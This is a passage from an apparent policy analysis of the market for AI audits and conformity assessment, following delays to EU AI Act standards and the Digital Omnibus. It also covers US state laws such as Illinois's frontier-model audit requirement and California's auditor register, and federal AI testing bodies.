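The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The request eventually covered ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. Slides from the Council of the EU show that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met the new deadline, Tamar would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

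CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in autumn 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that they suspended new projects unrelated to the Commission's request and had small groups of already active experts finish the drafts. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. A first edition could therefore contain faults that experts had already pointed out.

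Small drafting groups also give fewer people a say in questions such as what level of accuracy is "appropriate". A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerned the committee's transparency and its mix of experts. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

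### One standard finished

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one to complete the whole process. Its formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so it appears to have gone through the vote that the emergency measures would have let JTC 21 skip. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October.

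Companies could easily have misread the standard's status between those dates. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated 30 July, already called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. But the Commission had not yet cited it, so a company that followed it in August gained no presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 covers how a provider governs, documents and controls the development of its AI systems. Following it gives Tamar a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that it covers. The presumption does not extend to whether the ranking model treats applicants fairly, which depends on data and accuracy requirements that have no harmonised standard yet.

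The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. Companies that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of their paperwork, but they will have to find and fill the gaps, and consultants can sell them help with this.

The ten areas had reached these stages by late 2026:

| Area | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
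| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | Several | In development |

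The cybersecurity draft was originally due to go to enquiry by August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, so it was eight months late. The record-keeping draft was more than 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

Risk management matters most to Tamar, because it includes deciding which harms to look for. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished the risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The Finnish consultation notice, SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), describes a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. Finland consulted from May to July, but DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany did not begin until September.

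EN 18286 took about a year from enquiry to citation. If the drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 take as long, the Commission will cite them in about May 2027, leaving Tamar roughly six months to apply them. The drafts may take longer, since disagreements over how to measure risk or accuracy could be harder to settle than those over office procedures.

A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards in total and 35 in development. But the published documents include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI, neither of which helps Tamar prove that its software complies.

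### Too few authorities and assessors

By 2 August 2025, each member state also had to appoint a notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale. A week before the deadline, most member states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans. The delay also holds up testing companies, which cannot become notified bodies until their country has an authority that can designate them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that this was already affecting the assessors of medical devices that contain AI.

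The European Union's amending regulation cites the late arrival of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements as a reason for the postponement, but it does not state how many authorities or notified bodies were in place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps an unofficial country-by-country list, which it still called a work in progress in June 2026. Without a reliable count, nobody can estimate how many assessments Europe's notified bodies could carry out in a year. That capacity limits their potential revenue as much as demand does.

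### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its first version had no fixed start date for the high-risk duties. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate tools were available, the duties would begin six months later for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. Without this confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

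If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, Tamar's duties would have started on 1 September 2027. Companies would have had a guaranteed period with the finished standards, but could not have known in 2026 when it would begin.

Industry groups disagreed about this design, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted to tie the start date to the standards. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates.

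Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and made the proposal's two latest dates fixed. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
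| Marking AI-generated content, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The change probably makes little difference to when the duties begin. Under the Commission's version, Annex III duties would have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had confirmed before June 2027 that the standards were ready, which now looks unlikely. The change matters more if the standards are delayed again, because Tamar's duties will then begin without them unless the EU postpones the duties a second time. After one postponement, some companies may wait to see whether there is another.

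Assurance suppliers can plan more easily around a fixed date, even though the high-risk duties do not require Tamar to spend anything in 2026.

### Products that escape the rules

The delay also permanently exempts some products, because the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless the provider later changes its design significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model if the provider lawfully sold at least one before the deadline.

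Tamar could therefore sell one copy to the Irish supermarket in November 2027 and keep selling the same version in 2028 and 2029 without a conformity assessment. This exemption existed before the amendment, but the extra 16 months let more products qualify. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.

Software companies may gain less from the exemption than manufacturers of machines with fixed designs. Tamar will want to update its model as the job market changes, and after a significant redesign the system would have to meet the full requirements. Old systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not redesigned. A forecast of demand in 2028 should still leave out the systems that stay exempt.

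### Changes to conformity assessment

The amendment mainly makes it easier for existing notified bodies to take on AI. A testing company can now apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one for medical devices, if the product law allows this. A company designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. The amendment does not give outside certifiers any new part in assessing Tamar's software.

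Notified bodies for regulated products can also temporarily assess AI in those products before being designated under the Act, if their existing designation included checks on matters such as independence and competence. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for these products begin. Notified bodies that want to carry out the compulsory assessments will probably need full designation by August 2028, and authorities that were slow to designate anyone may receive many applications at once.

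The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, as some biometric systems do, the provider now applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, so private assessors keep the revenue, but the provider can no longer seek out a lenient one.

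Other changes reduce the number of assessments or the work in each. A component that only improves a product's convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

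### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is strongest for biometric systems, which a notified body must assess until a harmonised standard or common specification exists. If no member state has designated a notified body for emotion recognition, companies cannot legally sell such a system, however safe it is.

Tamar's problem was less severe, because it could have assessed its own software without a standard. But it would have had to decide what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a regulator disagreeing, and it might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. The law firm Cooley describes legal uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate conformity. The Commission could have reduced this uncertainty by writing common specifications itself, but those were late too.

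The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs. Weakening the duty to train staff in AI would save more, at €222.75 million. Assurance suppliers would have received only part of the money saved by the delay, since companies do much of this paperwork themselves. Niestadt notes that the Commission prepared no separate impact assessment for the proposal, saying the amendments were technical. The Commission also admitted that some compliance costs could exceed its original estimates, which supports critics who had thought them too low.

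Opponents of the delay mainly worried about the people AI affects. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected, and many campaign groups and citizens told the Commission the timetable did not need to change. For 16 more months, a job applicant whom Tamar's software marks down for a career break has to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. These laws can provide a remedy after the harm, but they do not require Tamar to test the software for such harm before selling it.

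The delay also penalises companies that prepared early. Based on the cost estimates in the Commission's 2021 study, a company of Tamar's size would pay about €62,000 a year for someone to maintain its quality system, or roughly €83,000 over 16 months. A rival that had done nothing would save that money and could build its system around the finished EN 18286 instead of guessing at its contents. Tamar may recover some of the money if customers prefer a supplier that is ready. Spending that continues during the delay is also evidence of how much demand regulation causes.

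In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the general aim of fixing the Act's practical problems. But they opposed the weaker training duty and a plan to stop registering systems that providers had decided were not high-risk, according to Niestadt. They also wanted strict limits on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.

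They got much of what they asked for. Providers that claim an exemption must still register their systems, though with less information. Registration matters to the assurance market because a company that wrongly claims an exemption avoids the whole conformity assessment, and a public entry makes the claim easier to challenge. Providers may use sensitive data for bias checks only where strictly necessary. The training duty remains but is weaker, since companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

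The EU could have answered some of the objections by postponing fewer duties. It postponed both the accuracy and the disclosure duties, although Tamar needs a standard much less to tell the supermarket about its model's known limits than to know how accurate the model must be.

### General-purpose models kept their timetable

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. They must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

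Article 55 of the Act adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by having testers try to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer could use its own staff.

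Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission has endorsed, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing them internally. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

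Under the second exception, a shortage of auditors, which would normally push up their fees, can instead excuse the developer from buying an evaluation. The exception is still reasonable, because a rushed test by unqualified people could give false reassurance.

The code also creates work inside developers' companies. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, examines the code's commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks. Developers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Most of this spending will be on salaries and computers rather than outside auditors.

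Signing the code does not provide the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an updated implementation timeline. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so. The law therefore requires the evaluation, but developers commit voluntarily to paying an outsider to do it.

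The AI Office's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model, and the office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. The Digital Omnibus also lets it appoint external auditors to help monitor the AI systems it supervises, so the regulator may become a customer of some private testers.

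By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such questions could increase demand for outside evaluation even without a new law, since a developer under investigation would benefit from evidence it did not produce itself.

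## US states require outside audits and register auditors, 2025–2026

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Two months after he signed it, California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. In the EU, by comparison, developers of the most capable models hire outside testers only if they sign a voluntary code.

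### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Illinois built on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both apply mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents.

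The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026 without an audit requirement, although legislators had considered one twice. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. These audits would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis.

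Events in New York were similar. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wanted AI companies to have a safety plan reviewed by a third party. His original bill required large developers to hire auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated further changes that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

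The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the state's law, requires developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could probably say so and still comply, though the admission might embarrass it. The bill does not require an audit, although Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, writes that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

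The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as "the right starting point", because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its public behaviour. But much of what a company promises in its framework, such as testing before release or protecting a model from theft, happens inside the company, where outsiders cannot check it.

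### Which companies Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to admit an outside auditor. It uses the same two thresholds as the other states. The threshold of 10^26 operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into stages.

Suppose a start-up trains a model above this limit and has revenue of $200 million. It must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but it does not need an auditor. If a group with $400 million in revenue then buys the start-up, their combined revenue exceeds $500 million and the start-up becomes a large frontier developer. From 2028, it would have 90 days before the audit duty applied. Tamar, with its 50 employees and hiring software, is far below both thresholds.

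The Act also covers a narrow set of harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes harms such as the unfair rejection of job applicants, however many people it affects.

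The duties start in stages. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will publish a list of the developers that file. The list should show which developers must buy an audit, whereas nobody could establish which employers had to buy one under New York City's hiring law.

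The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into that year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit beforehand to find problems. Some auditors could therefore earn money from the law before audits become mandatory.

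### An audit of promises

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty. The framework must cover ten topics, including the following:

- thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- measures to reduce that risk, and a review of them before release
- the use of third parties to assess risks
- security for unreleased models
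- risks from models that the company uses internally.

The auditor must therefore determine whether the framework covers these topics and whether the company did what it promised. Section 10 also requires a report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because these are in other sections. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

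The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge and have enough authority. If the head of safety can object to a release but the sales director can overrule the objection without giving a reason, a good auditor would report it.

These requirements do not make the auditor decide whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model gives useful answers to more than half. A new model gives useful answers to 90, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, counted correctly and followed its rule. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether half was a sensible limit or whether the questions were any good.

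Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledges this limit. He told Dougherty that an evaluator could confirm a company had done everything in its framework, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He thinks the next step is for outsiders to judge the risks themselves.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one limited way to assess whether the model itself is dangerous. If the developer had announced that its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor would have to decide whether 90 useful answers made that claim misleading. But if the developer had said little in public, the auditor would have no such claim to check.

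An ISO/IEC 42001 audit also examines procedures, but outside experts wrote that standard, whereas an AI developer writes most of the criteria for its own Illinois audit. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise to run "appropriate tests" is easier to keep and harder to audit than a promise to ask 200 specific questions. New York's law may reduce this problem, because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and a company will probably want to use one framework for every state. Developers must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly.

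TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the audit requirement. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told legislators that Illinois would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. This criticism is fair because the Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and there is little agreement on what those are for AI safety. The audit's narrow scope partly addresses the problem, since checking whether a company asked 200 questions takes much less judgement than deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release. The objection would be much stronger against the wider evaluation that Wisor wants.

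Illinois gives auditors about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare, while California's abandoned proposal would have given them more than four years. If few competent firms exist by 2028, developers may have to choose between an expensive audit and a superficial one. The EU's code of practice makes an exception for developers that cannot find an auditor, but the Illinois Act does not.

### Access, independence and penalties

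The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A general accounting firm could qualify by hiring such people.

The Act does not expressly forbid auditors from reviewing a framework they helped write, although ordinary auditing standards might. It also sets no waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job with the developer. The whole industry faces the problem of how far any rules can protect auditors' judgement while their clients pay them.

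Auditors have stronger access rights than most voluntary evaluators could expect. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can restrict how the auditor handles them, for example by banning copies and requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Such limits are reasonable for information that could help someone steal a model, but they could make it harder for the auditor to document its findings.

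Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The report must cover these points:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- the quality of its internal controls
- how the auditor did the work, who took part and how it managed conflicts of interest.

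Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This goes further than the voluntary arrangement that Byrne criticised in Britain, but the company still makes the first decision about what to redact. Even officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version, although the Act's confidentiality rules provide for cases in which they hold the full one.

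A developer that fails to get an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor's finding could lead directly to a case. Only the attorney general can bring such cases.

The first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue. If a thorough audit cost, hypothetically, $4 million, paying the fine would be cheaper. But refusing an audit would be conspicuous, because the state will have published the developer's name and anyone will be able to see that no report has appeared.

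### California regulates auditors instead of requiring audits

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The requirements apply to auditors, though StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to them as "California's new audit requirements".

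The register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to *AB 1405* (2026), a page in CalMatters' database of California bills, the enacted law defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and that are necessary to comply with state law.

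Suppose that in 2029 Tamar hires a firm to review the procedures she uses to comply with California's discrimination law. This review is probably a covered audit, so the firm would have to be on the register. If the firm only runs Tamar's model on sample applications and compares selection rates, it is less clear whether the work is covered, because the firm is measuring the model's results rather than the company's controls. The state can issue regulations to settle such cases.

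The definition changed as the bills moved through the legislature. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, another committee analysis, the registration bill once covered only audits required by state statute, so it would not have applied to audits of compliance with SB 53, which requires none. The final wording also covers audits that companies buy voluntarily. SB 813 once defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with the wording about internal controls, which focuses more on the organisation and less on the product.

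California's definition could affect the Illinois audits too. Large developers will probably use one framework to comply with both states' laws, so an auditor who reviews the controls behind it for Illinois would also be reviewing controls that California requires. Some of these auditors may therefore have to register in California from 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, the California laws under which it conducts audits, and its operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that the auditor's methods are accurate. Registration requires no test of competence, so it is closer to disclosure than to the professional registration the British government considered.

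The conduct rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor must decline work if a relationship with the client would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not evaluate controls that it materially designed. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward, but legislators weakened that rule, and staff can now take one as soon as their part in the audit ends.

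AB 1405 gives licensed accountants an advantage. It treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's existing standards, and it has a similar provision for their reports. This avoids duplication and makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. A small company of AI specialists has to build its own compliance system, even if its staff know more about models.

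The audit report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The public can report misconduct through the state's website, and the state can refer an auditor for enforcement or remove it from the register. The California State Senate's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 1405*, lists Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai as supporters and industry associations including TechCA as opponents.

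### What designation adds

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the state gives to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The state's Government Operations Agency will judge whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of their clients. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fees cannot depend on its conclusions.

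The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, so the first IVOs may come later. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also try to align the criteria with existing audit standards and allow companies to reuse similar audits.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause stating that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. The designation could still bring in customers. StateScoop reports that California now makes AI vendors address risks such as bias when they seek state contracts. An IVO's report might help Tamar sell to a state agency, but Tamar could use other evidence, and SB 813 does not instruct public buyers to prefer IVOs.

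### The legal benefit that SB 813 lost

An earlier version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, had a much stronger way to attract customers. Under that version, the attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. Each body would submit a plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. It would certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates from those that no longer met its requirements.

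Developers would have had a reason to pay for this certificate because it would have helped them in lawsuits. For example, a customer might sue after a home-repair chatbot gave her wrong instructions for a gas boiler and the boiler exploded and injured her. Changes to the bill reduced how much certification would help the developer in such a case.

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | What it would mean for the injured customer |
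|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Certification is an affirmative defence to liability | She loses if the developer proves that the chatbot was certified when she was injured |
| Next version | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | She can win, but must produce evidence that overcomes the presumption |
| Enacted version | An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The court weighs the audit along with the other evidence |

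The presumption was weaker than it sounds, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway. Its main effect might have been on how judges instructed juries and how easily developers could settle cases cheaply. The enacted wording is weaker still, because courts could probably have considered a relevant audit without it. The wording also applies to any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, whether or not an IVO carried it out.

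Losing the legal benefit could reduce demand for voluntary certification. In an invented example, a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $200 million judgment, an expected annual loss of $2 million. If certification with a strong legal benefit halves that loss, it is worth $1 million a year, and a $500,000 certificate is a good purchase. If an audit without the benefit reduces the loss by only 5 per cent, it is worth $100,000 a year, and the developer has no financial reason to pay $500,000 for it.

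There are good arguments for such a benefit. It encourages companies to seek outside scrutiny without the legislature having to define every test, and certifiers can update their methods faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. It also gives careful developers some certainty while the standard of care remains unsettled. Requiring developers to keep the certificate current would give certifiers some influence over a product after its release.

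The strongest argument against the affirmative defence is that the injured customer would bear much of the loss from a bad certificate. The developer can look for a lenient certifier, and she has no say in the choice. She could then lose her case even if she proved that the developer knew about the faulty boiler instructions. Certification would also weaken the developer's incentive to fix dangers that the certifier's tests do not cover.

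A presumption avoids the worst of these results, because she could still introduce that proof. But it would still give legal weight to tests before anyone knew which ones predict harm, and to certificates that might be out of date after the next model update. Much depends on whether the state can recognise and remove bad certifiers. Since California has not yet written its criteria, legislators had good reason to leave the benefit out. They could add it later if IVOs prove reliable, but until then SB 813 offers auditors an official designation with few obvious customers.

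In the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That accurately describes the law's designation system, but the compulsory assessments are in Illinois.

### A patchwork or a national standard

Companies that operate across the United States now face three similar laws.

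| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

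Levi and colleagues call state AI laws an "emerging patchwork", and large developers pressed for a single federal framework instead. The differences among these three laws probably add only modest costs. The thresholds are the same and the required frameworks overlap heavily, so a developer can write one document and report every incident within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

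Compliance would become expensive if several states required separate audits against different criteria, but so far only Illinois requires an audit. New York's A11636 and Virginia's study of IVOs are proposals, and neither creates statutory demand.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. It passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead, but that aligned state laws could set a national direction. The companies' support is some evidence that they consider the audit workable, but weaker evidence that it is demanding, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily and the law extends that practice to competitors that had disclosed less.

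The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override these laws. If federal rules leave state law in place, the Illinois Act lets a developer comply with them instead, but only if they include independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A federal law that required only disclosure would not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress also overrode state law. New York's equivalent provision covers only incident reporting.

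## US federal testing and the White House accord, 2023–2026

No federal law requires the largest AI developers to pay for an audit, though Illinois will require it from 2028. Since 2023 the federal government has collected developers' own test results and tested some models itself. In September 2026 it obtained a promise from six companies to hire outside auditors.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

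President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a federal testing requirement. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to give the government the results of their safety tests. A company could run those tests with its own staff, so the order guaranteed no work for outside testers. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". His advisers Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio cite the new order in their introduction to the administration's AI Action Plan, which gives the goal as "global AI dominance".

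The government's AI testing body continued under Trump but was renamed twice. Biden's Commerce Department had set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

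Developers let the Center test their models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and more followed in May 2026. The testers mainly look for abilities that threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They do not check whether Tamar's hiring software treats applicants fairly.

The Center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The Center has stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

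In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the Center would answer to two White House officials. The White House attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the move will bring the Center more influence and money. Both could happen, but a customer has less reason to rely on a test if someone with a political interest can decide whether to publish the result.

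### Whether free tests replace paid ones

Suppose a developer plans to pay a private firm a hypothetical $2 million to test how well its new model can hack. If the Center runs a similar test for free, using classified knowledge of real attacks that the firm lacks, the developer may cancel the order.

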